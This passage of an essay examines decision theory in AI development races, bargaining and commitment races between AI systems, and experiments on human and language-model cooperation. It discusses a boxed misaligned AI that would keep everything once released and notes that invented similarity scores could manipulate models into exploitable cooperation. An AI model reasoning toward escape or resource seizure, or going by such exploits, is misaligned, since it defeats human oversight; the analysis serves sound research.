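But learning who is ahead can also end a race. *pause from behind losing heroically*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the trailing developer may do best to stop and make this clear to the leader, who can then slow down and take more care. According to the essay, this works only if the leader doesn't slow down so much that it loses its lead, second place brings no prize worth racing for, and the trailing developer prefers a world run by its rival to a takeover by AI. Under these conditions, the trailing developer will lose whatever it does, and can affect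 only how dangerous the leader's victory will be. It doesn't need to be confident that the leader will slow down, since any chance of this reduces the risk.

A causal reasoner would accept this argument, so the decision rule makes no difference when the gap is too large to close. The rule matters most in a close race between hostile developers who know their positions, and in that case only an updateless rule would help. States may find it hard to meet the condition that the loser could live with the winner. Two companies that want similar things from AI could more plausibly meet it.

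### Could the winner reward a rival who slowed down?

Some writers on AI safety have proposed a way for rivals to slow down without a treaty. Alice and Bob run competing AI companies. Each wants more time to make their system safe but fears that the other would use the time to win. Under the proposal, both slow down, and whoever ends up with a safe superintelligence tells it to serve a mixture of both developers' values. The loser's share depends partly on how likely the loser would have been to follow the same plan. Bob cannot fool Alice's superintelligence about this, so he has a reason to follow the plan sincerely.

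To see whether the incentive works, suppose a developer gets 1 if its own safe system serves only its own values, and 0 if there is a disaster or its rival takes everything. Assume that if both go slowly, each is equally likely to win and the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If only Bob races, he wins 60 percent of the time, but his system then has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Without the plan, Bob expects 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 if both go slowly and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 if he races alone. With the plan, if he races, he loses his share of Alice's victory but keeps all of his own. These effects cancel if he values half the future exactly half as much as the whole. Going slowly is then still worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so he still races.

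Bob has a reason to slow down only if half the future is worth more than about 57 percent of the whole to him. That could easily be true, because he may have little use for more than a few billion galaxies, or because he and Alice may want mostly compatible things. If a half share is worth 0.8 to him, he gets 0.76 if both go slowly, well above 0.54. How they would agree on the shares is a separate bargaining problem.

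The plan also relies on several other premises:

- The winner will pay.
- The winner's system can work out what the loser would have done.
- Neither developer is too confident of winning, or of its own safety.

Decision theory matters most for the premise that the winner will pay. Once Alice has won, she is in the same position as the leading player who could seize everything. If she cares only about her own values, she would keep everything under CDT or EDT, but would pay if she were updateless. A causal reasoner would also pay if she had built the promise into her system before launch and could not remove it, but Bob would need some way to check that she had.

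Bob can find a reason to slow down using only causal reasoning. Slowing down leaves evidence that can cause Alice's system to reward him later. If he trusts her to reward him, he would count the reward as an effect of slowing down.

With a half share worth 0.8, Alice's system does not have to judge Bob's past intentions very accurately. Suppose it is equally likely to mistake a sincere rival for a racer and a racer for a sincere rival. Following the plan is still better than racing alone if the system makes each mistake less than about 37 percent of the time. The judgment may still be difficult, because the system must work out what Bob would have done with a victory he never had. He may not have known himself, and the evidence may be gone. Bob must also believe that the system will be accurate enough before he slows down, when no such system exists yet.

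Overconfidence is a more immediate problem. In the same example, Bob would expect to do better by racing if he thought it gave him more than an 84 percent chance of winning. If he also thought that racing added no danger, the threshold would fall to 80 percent. A developer convinced that its own system will be safe at any speed has little to gain from a slower rival except insurance against losing.

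### Are the real racers alike enough?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the situation as a classic Prisoner's Dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks losing.

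That description fits a Stag Hunt equally well. Which game it is depends on whether a laboratory would still race if it were sure all the others had stopped. A laboratory's call for a joint slowdown does not show whether it would, because a laboratory that intended to cheat would make the same call.

Researchers' estimates of the danger are somewhat more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios. If building carried the same chance of disaster, and a disaster were at least 9 times as bad as winning is good, the race would be a Stag Hunt for anyone who shared his estimate. But company leaders and governments make the decisions, and they may see both the risk and the prize differently.

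The laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and face similar commercial pressures. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours.

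This was a striking match, but poor evidence for the kind of link that matters to FDT. The other three were responding to Amodei's essay, so his choice influenced theirs causally. They were also endorsing a slowdown, which requires giving up much less than carrying one out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that they had only been seeking favorable regulation or trying to influence the election. Rivals who suspect that a warning is manipulative, as in the model of early warnings, would draw the same conclusion.

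When the participants explain why they won't stop alone, they mostly reason as CDT recommends. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead. This warning and Bessent's argument that America can't pause because China won't both treat China's pace as fixed while America chooses its own. As long as both sides reason this way, neither has much reason to treat its own restraint as evidence of the other's, so *b* should be close to zero. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, EDT would require a matching probability above 0.81, and nobody has shown that the probability for rival governments is close to that.

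Some of the laboratories' steps make more sense as assurance. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei presents this as the step that makes promises about pace verifiable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also describes how companies copy one another's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This influence between rivals is causal, so it works whether or not they think alike.

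Governments have so far provided only part of the assurance the laboratories asked for. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

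### Would stopping alone bring others along?

In the autumn of 2026, the writer Scott Alexander started an argument about whether people at AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He opposed making this the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's order of preference, which starts with a mutual pause that includes governments, then a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

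Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause on a trial basis. It would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if the others did not follow. In the race model, such a trial could be worthwhile even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that *q* = 5 percent, D = 9W, and a failed trial reduces Row's chance of winning from 50 to 45 percent. Failure then lowers Row's expected payoff by 0.095W, while success spares it the 0.45W that it expects to lose in a race. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that Column follows is above about 17 percent.

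Even a causal reasoner in Column's position has a reason to follow Row in pausing. If Column keeps building, Row will resume, so Column can't win unopposed. Its only options are a joint pause worth 0 and a race worth about −0.36W, provided that each side can tell whether the other has secretly restarted. Irving thinks it would be difficult in practice to get companies to agree to this, because they would have to use ambiguous evidence about their rivals' reasoning to decide whether the pause had worked, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

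In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects on more general grounds to the idea that the "good guys" should race ahead. He attributes to Alexander a plan in which the most safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause together near the point of greatest danger, and release a safe system just before the others catch up. Buterin asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way, since people on both sides of most conflicts believe they are in the right.

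As a moral test, this doesn't require any link between the racers' choices. It is also a reasonable forecast if each side already thinks of itself as the good side, because they will all speed up. But a company that gave up the plan for Buterin's reason would change its rivals' behavior only if they found the same argument convincing, or if they saw the company stop and had some reason to do the same.

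## Bargaining and the race to commit first

Suppose two AI developers agree to slow down and share whatever the winner gains. They still have to settle how much each will get, which their willingness to cooperate doesn't determine. DiGiovanni thinks many writers on AI overlook this because they think of every failure to cooperate as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a *collective action problem*, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, the players agree on a better outcome and need a way to reach it. In a *bargaining problem*, they all want to avoid conflict but prefer different ways of avoiding it. Chicken is a bargaining problem because each driver wants the other to swerve.

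### Cooperate on whose terms?

Two programs that can read each other's code can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by each promising to cooperate if the other does. When there is something to divide, that promise is too vague because it doesn't specify which split counts as cooperation. Suppose two AI systems, Row and Column, each demand a share of a resource worth 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise they fight, and both get nothing. Each owner might submit a program that accepts only a 60–40 split in its own favor. The demands would then add up to 120, and the programs would fight even though both are willing to cooperate.

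An agreed standard of fairness would help, but there are several. The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Both recommend 50–50 if the players value the resource equally. Now suppose that Column has no use for more than 50 units:

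| | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 50 | 50 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If Row believes in the second formula and Column in the first, their demands add up to about 117, even though each sincerely thinks it is asking for no more than its fair share.

They could try to agree on a formula first, but each formula favors one of them, so choosing one is another bargaining problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes the result as "incompatibility problems all the way down". It also argues that giving AI systems good goals would not remove the difficulty. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe.

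### The race

A player who can bind itself to a demand may get what it wants without persuading anyone that the demand is fair. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, each wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt, which Kokotajlo calls a *commitment race*.

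In a simple version, each system can either lock in a demand for 60 or wait to see what the other does. A system that waits will accept 40 if the other has locked in. If both wait, they split the resource equally.

| | Column waits | Column locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Row locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Two capable agents could reach the worst cell as follows:

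1. Row sees that Column will accept 40 once it learns that Row can't back down, since 40 is better than nothing.
2. Row also sees that Column can do the same to it, so waiting is risky.
3. Row therefore locks in its demand before finding out what Column has done.
4. Column, reasoning in the same way, has done the same.
5. Each discovers the other's commitment when neither can withdraw.

Two agents can make incompatible commitments if there is a delay between making a commitment and verifying the other side's. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent before either can check the other's commitment.

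In a commitment race, an agent can gain the advantage of being first before it actually commits. If Column can predict that Row will commit tomorrow, Column may give way today. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, because an agent may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. This puts pressure on agents to commit while they still know very little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When the systems meet years later, these different standards lead them to war.

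One objection is that a capable system would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early applies before the system is wise enough to do so. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. But people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas software may be able to do so by altering its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to protect their reputations. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and argues only that the stakes justify more work on it.

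### Ignoring the other side's demand

If Row is updateless, it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned of Column's demand, so Column gains nothing by committing first. This works well for Row if Column adapts. But if Column is also updateless, neither lets the other's demand influence its decision, and as DiGiovanni points out, they are then back in a simultaneous game of Chicken.

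Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, traces this to a trade-off. An agent that is aggressive only when its opponent isn't will never cause a crash, but an opponent who knows this can safely be aggressive. An agent whose behavior doesn't depend on the opponent's is harder to exploit but more likely to crash. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

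Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since they can learn a fact and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees. But the earlier self had to decide which facts should affect its later behavior, and different agents may choose differently because they started with different beliefs.

Suppose that Row's training included many disputes like the one in the table, and that 90 percent of its opponents waited. Column trained elsewhere and had the same experience. Before learning anything about each other, both make this calculation:

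- Lock in 60: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54
- Wait: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49

Both lock in and get nothing. Locking in looks better to any agent that thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to wait. If the two had accurate beliefs and played the game's mixed equilibrium, each would lock in 20 percent of the time. Both would lock in only 4 percent of the time, and each would get 48 on average.

A link between their choices could prevent the fight. Let *b* again be the probability that Column's choice follows from the same procedure as Row's. If Row follows FDT and has the beliefs above, locking in is worth 54 × (1 − *b*) and waiting is worth 50*b* + 49 × (1 − *b*), so Row waits if *b* is above 1/11. If *b* is above 1/6, Row waits no matter how sure it is that unrelated opponents would give in. These thresholds are much lower than in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma because a fight is so much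 worse than an equal split. However, an FDT agent that sets *b* near zero can enter a commitment race like any other agent.

*Open-minded updatelessness* is meant to make early commitments less foolish. The agent does what its earlier self would have wanted if that self had known about possibilities the agent has since discovered. If Row committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky split only because it didn't know of Nash's, it could now reconsider. But Row might know both formulas and still prefer the one that gives it 66.7. DiGiovanni concludes that the proposal can correct commitments made in ignorance, but leaves agents with the same incentive to demand more.

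A defender of the idea replied to Soto that an open-minded agent can abandon the policy if it learns of a specific way the policy would backfire, and that if it knows of none, it has no good reason to expect harm. This is a reasonable defense of open-mindedness as a standard for one agent, but two agents can both meet the standard and still make incompatible demands.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

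Yudkowsky proposes making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose Row considers 50–50 fair and Column demands 60. If Row always accepts, Column gains by demanding too much, but if Row always refuses, they get no deal even when they sincerely disagree about what is fair. Row can instead accept with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable, in this case below 50/60, or about 83 percent. At 80 percent, Column expects 0.8 × 60 = 48, less than the 50 it would get by asking for half. If Column sincerely considers 60 fair and demands it, the two still make a deal four times out of five.

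This deters Column only if Column knows Row's policy when it chooses its demand. Otherwise, Column's best demand depends on which opponents it expects to face. Suppose it expects a fraction *s* to always accept 40 and the rest to respond as Row does. Demanding 60 is then worth 60*s* + 48 × (1 − *s*) on average, which is more than 50 if *s* is above 1/6. A Column that expects more than a sixth of its opponents to always accept 40 will therefore commit to 60, even if every opponent it actually meets follows Yudkowsky's policy. Row can refuse more often to discourage this, but then more honest disagreements will end without a deal.

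DiGiovanni puts the objection more generally. Row refuses to let Column's demand determine its own policy because it doesn't want to be exploited, so it should not be confident that Column will let Row's policy determine Column's demand.

Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to limit losses when demands are incompatible. Each side starts from the split it considers fair and makes a series of counteroffers, each much worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side than the last. Suppose that both start by asking for 60, and that each counteroffer lowers the proposer's share by 4 and the other side's by 1. Their offers meet where both get about 33. This wastes a third of the resource but is far better than fighting. Row would not gain by asking for more, since starting at 66 would leave it with about 31.

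It is hard to get both sides to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that expects a friendly AI to back down if the alternative is war. If Clippy joins the scheme, war is no longer the alternative, and the friendly AI may demand more, so Clippy refuses to join. The friendly AI could promise to make the same demand whether or not Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded if Clippy had not joined.

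### Making conflict less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the parties bargain so that each is at least as well off as it would have been, whatever they would otherwise have done. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies players who each send a representative to play for them. The players coordinate on new instructions to the representatives without trying to predict how the game will go.

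In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that turns out to contain oil, and each can send its army to annex it. Suppose both countries tell their representatives to press or drop the claim without sending troops, but to treat a clash of claims as if it meant war. The representatives then have the same reasons to insist or give way as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries still reach a settlement if they would have reached one before, but end up in a diplomatic deadlock if they would have gone to war.

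This approach avoids having to predict which equilibrium will occur. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) asks whether it would be better for two people to play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer normally depends on how they would play Chicken. But if one game is a safe improvement on another, its outcome is better however the uncertainty is resolved. This guarantee depends on representatives playing games with the same structure in the same way.

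A *surrogate goal* applies the idea to threats. An AI system comes to care about some harmless event as much as it cares about a real disaster. An extortionist can then threaten to cause the harmless event instead, and if bargaining fails, nobody suffers much. This works only if the system is as willing to give in to the new threat as to the old one. Otherwise, the extortionist will keep threatening the disaster.

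*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses *renegotiation*, in which each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands clash, both programs propose a better outcome and adopt it if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player has reason to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

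The main difficulty is that making conflict less costly may encourage players to risk it. Suppose renegotiation gives Row and Column 30 each when both lock in 60. In the mixed equilibrium, this would have the following effects:

| | Chance that each locks in | Chance that demands clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A clash gives each 0** | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| **A clash gives each 30, demands unchanged** | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |
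| **A clash gives each 30, demands adjust** | 50% | 25% | 45 |

The improvement is safe only if the players bargain as if conflict would still hurt them as much as before. If they change how they bargain, both end up worse off than without renegotiation. DiGiovanni therefore expects each side to take part only if doing so won't lead the other to demand more. Clippy had the same worry, and DiGiovanni considers the exact condition an open question.

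A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other commitments, and a well-meant safety rule could prevent this. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out.

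### Will capable agents converge?

Optimists think these difficulties will disappear as AI systems become more capable. War wastes resources that both sides could have shared, so two superintelligent systems have a strong incentive to find a procedure that avoids it. If one procedure is best, both should find it. Yudkowsky expects agents that reason well about logical links between their choices to solve bargaining in this way.

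The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure from a rival's commitments by making its own commitments before simulating the rival. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw. The essay now claims only that its solution could stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence is enough to avoid commitment races, because the other side becomes more intelligent too. As a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Better reasoners can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto thinks it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will easily avoid these races when they interact.

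DiGiovanni replies to the optimists that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure. Two agents that both use FDT may still differ in how they model the dispute, which evidence about the other they notice, and what shortcuts they take when an exact calculation is too hard. These differences weaken the link between their choices. An agent confident that its rival will give in also has a reason to make its own reasoning less like the rival's.

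There is also no single best way to bargain that training is bound to find, because what works depends on the other bargainers. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to differences between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of a sum, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually 42 to 48 percent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

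DiGiovanni's argument that convergence isn't guaranteed is the stronger one, but it doesn't predict war. DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. Developers could make conflict less likely by building compatible bargaining rules into their systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers may find it easier to agree on these rules than their systems would, because the developers don't yet know which rules will favor them. Two systems that use the same bargaining module could easily have a *b* above the 1/6 needed in the example.

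### Agents with nothing to offer

All the bargainers so far could hurt or help each other. Some people hope that non-causal decision theories would also make a powerful AI generous to humans who could do neither, but Nate Soares argued in 2022 that this hope misunderstands the theories. An FDT agent that wants only paperclips will cooperate only when cooperating produces more paperclips.

Suppose humans have such an AI locked in a box and hope that it will give them half the universe if they release it. Once free, it can keep everything. Let *r* be the probability that they release it if it would keep everything, and *r* + *b* the probability if it would share. Sharing is the better policy for the AI only if (*r* + *b*)/2 is greater than *r*, which means the humans must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would share as one that would not.

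Soares thinks humans could not meet this condition without understanding the AI's mind in great depth. If they only partly understand its code, guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will share, and release it anyway, they would just as readily have released an AI that would not share. The AI's later choice then has no influence on their decision, so it has no reason to share. Soares adds that people who could read an AI's intentions that accurately could probably build one that shared their values in the first place.

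If the humans asked for less, the AI's choice would not need to affect the chance of release as much for agreeing to be worthwhile. One star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so the AI should give up that much if doing so made even a minute difference to the chance of release. Soares still expects it to refuse, because a superintelligence could examine what the humans had checked and become almost certain that they had missed the relevant part of its mind. This step is more speculative because it requires extraordinary confidence about what the humans would have done.

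The argument allows for deals between rivals such as Alice and Bob, because Bob can slow down or race depending on what he expects Alice to do if she wins. It also allows for a kind AI, but only if the AI's goals include human welfare.

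## What people and language models do

Selfish causal reasoners never cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but people often do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites meta-analyses that put the average cooperation rate at about 37 percent. The people who cooperate may be reasoning as EDT recommends, but they may also care about the other player or not have thought the game through.

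*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in what each player got from mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent, and players' guesses about the rate rose too. A selfish causal reasoner would defect in all four games. An evidential reasoner might cooperate when the payoff is high enough, because a larger payoff lowers the probability of matching choices that EDT requires for cooperation. But a person who likes to repay cooperation would also cooperate more as the payoff rose, because they would gain less by defecting against a cooperator.

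*Evidential equilibria* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2013) argues that people often treat their own act as a sign of what others will do. That would explain why people's choices and their expectations of others are correlated. The correlation could also arise because people first form an expectation about the other player and then use it to decide whether to cooperate.

### Hofstadter's friends and readers

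In 1983 Hofstadter asked 20 friends and acquaintances to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with that choice applying against each of the other 19. In each pairing, both players earned $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Under EDT, a player should cooperate in this game if the probability that another player makes the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

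Fourteen of the 20 defected, although Hofstadter had hoped that thoughtful people would find the superrational answer. Each defector earned $43 and each of the six cooperators earned $15, but everyone would have earned $57 if all 20 had cooperated. The six cooperators are weak evidence for superrationality, because people may also cooperate with a friend's friends out of goodwill.

Hofstadter then offered the readers of *Scientific American* a lottery. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked, and the prize was $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Superrational readers would each have used a random device to enter with a tiny probability, so that about one entry arrived in total. Some readers instead claimed a googol (10¹⁰⁰) entries or more. A few such claims were enough to reduce the prize to practically nothing, so its size is little evidence of how the other readers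 reasoned.

### Cooperating only in the dark

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found a pattern that is hard to explain by kindness. Eighty students played a series of games that included several one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against different opponents. Sometimes they learned the opponent's choice before making their own.

| What the player knew | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
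| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's choice | 37% |

If the students had cooperated only out of kindness or to repay kindness, the last figure should have been between 3 and 16 percent, depending on how likely they thought the opponent was to have cooperated. The actual rate was more than twice the upper limit.

EDT can explain this. A player who doesn't know the opponent's choice can treat their own as evidence about it, but that evidence is worthless once they find out what the opponent chose. In this game, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate if they think the probability that both players will make the same choice is above 57 percent. Students at the same university might well think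 it is that high.

Shafir and Tversky explain the result as a failure to think through the possibilities. A student who knows what the opponent did can easily see that defecting gives a higher payoff. One who doesn't know would have to consider each case separately to see this, and may instead think about which outcome would be best for both players. Shafir and Tversky call some of this behavior "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the other player without really believing it. They interpret choices in Newcomb's problem in a similar way.

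Both explanations predict the rates in the table. An experiment could distinguish them by varying how alike the players are. Evidential reasoners should cooperate less with an opponent who thinks differently from them, while people who merely fail to consider both cases have no reason to.

In a 1999 study by Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger, 59 pairs of identical twins cooperated more in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than 37 pairs of fraternal twins did. This difference can be explained without evidential reasoning. Identical twins also tend to be closer, and according to evolutionary theory, they have more reason to help each other. Suppose each twin values the other's payoff in proportion to the genes they share, so that *w* is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for fraternal ones. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is then worth 1 more than defecting to an identical twin, and a fraternal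 twin is indifferent. Fear of retaliation could have contributed too, because the game was repeated.

Confusion is also common. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had students play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against a computer that they knew was using grim trigger. The students had no reason to be kind to the computer, and a causal reasoner could calculate the best reply to its strategy. Only 1 to 3 percent played exactly as rational choice predicts, and only 3 to 8 percent did so at least 95 percent of the time. If people make so many mistakes when they know the other player's strategy, their choices against an opponent whose strategy they don't know are poor evidence of which decision theory they follow.

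### Telling models how alike they are

People rarely know precisely how similar they are to an opponent, but researchers can give a language model a number. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to each of the standard payoffs. The researchers stated the similarity between the two players' decision-making as a percentage, which they defined as how alike the players were in reasoning about the same strategic problem. They also told each model that the other player had the same information and was trying to maximise its own points.

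The researchers tried scores from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and collected ten answers from each model at each score. Each answer gave the model's probability of choosing each act. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time.

When given a score, six models never cooperated at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

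The other three behaved differently:

- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, when it did so 70 percent of the time. Above that score, its cooperation fell back to zero.
- GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two acts at every score and became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose.

Each score comes from only ten answers, but these differences are too large to be noise. The models were chosen mostly because they are cheap to run, so larger models from the same companies may behave differently.

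### Why the models cooperated

The six models that switched probably didn't do so out of kindness. The researchers used another model to classify the reasons given in each written chain of thought. Maximising its own payoff was important to every model, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases. A model's written reasoning may not have produced its choice, but these reasons are consistent with how the choices changed with the payoffs.

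Kundu and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 changed the models' behavior little. In another test, they raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowers the theoretical threshold from *b* = 1/2 to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated in that test, even at scores of 10 to 30 percent. Gemini at its highest reasoning setting came closest to the theory, defecting below a score of 50 percent, treating the two acts as equally good at 50, and cooperating above it.

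Some of the remaining variation comes from the ambiguity of the word "similar". A score of 60 percent similar doesn't specify what the other player does in the other 40 percent of cases. Most often, the models treated the other player as defecting in those cases, so the score works like *b* and cooperating is the better choice above 50 percent. A few times, they treated the other player as doing the opposite of whatever they did, which makes the score a matching probability with a threshold of 75 percent. The six models reached full cooperation at scores around or between these two thresholds.

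Claude Haiku 4.5 gave arguments from both sides of the old debate about whether to cooperate with a twin. At 80 percent similarity, it sometimes calculated that cooperating would bring 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At 100 percent, it reasoned that defecting is the dominant choice, that an identical reasoner would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Binmore makes the same objection to what he calls the fallacy of the twins. GPT 5.4 mini also gave much the same argument for defecting.

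The wording also affected the models' choices. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. DeepSeek became slightly less cooperative, while Gemini hardly changed. An ideal evidential reasoner would treat "30 percent different" and "70 percent similar" as the same fact.

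### More players and other games

The effect was much weaker in a public goods game with three players. Gemini still cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60 percent, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Gemma contributed only when the score was 100 percent. Claude stopped contributing altogether.

A model might reason that if each of the other two players has a 50 percent chance of joining it, both will join only a quarter of the time. That is correct, but it doesn't justify refusing to contribute, because the theoretical threshold in this game is still *b* = 1/2. Most of the models therefore cooperated less than the theory recommends.

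In the Stag Hunt, the models usually hunted stag without being told anything about similarity, so high similarity scores changed little, but low ones made the models more cautious. In Chicken, most models yielded about 90 percent of the time when given no score, which is close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. Almost any similarity score led them to yield every time, but at a score of zero Gemini yielded only 70 percent of the time and Gemma never did. Both reasoned that a completely different driver would do the opposite, so they could safely go straight. But two unrelated drivers can make the same choice, and two Gemmas told they were 0 percent similar would both go straight and crash every time.

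### Scores that mean nothing

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose in this game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told the models where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included decision theory problems, moral dilemmas, a personality test, a questionnaire about career interests and a very hard academic exam. Two sources depended only on chance. An outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each model, and the score measured how often the results matched.

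The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on matching coin tosses and dice. Of the models tested, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time when the meaningless score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told that a score existed but was unavailable. People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

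This weakens the case that the models were carefully applying EDT. Given a number, they often did the calculation correctly but seldom checked whether the number measured anything relevant. Someone could therefore invent a score, get many of them to cooperate, and then exploit them.

### How much did real scores help?

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and had them play one another. They gave all five the same 150 questions from each of four tests and measured how often their answers agreed. In another version, each model read a partner's answers, explanations or both and judged how similar the partner was to itself, without knowing what the judgment was for. During the game, the players saw only the resulting score.

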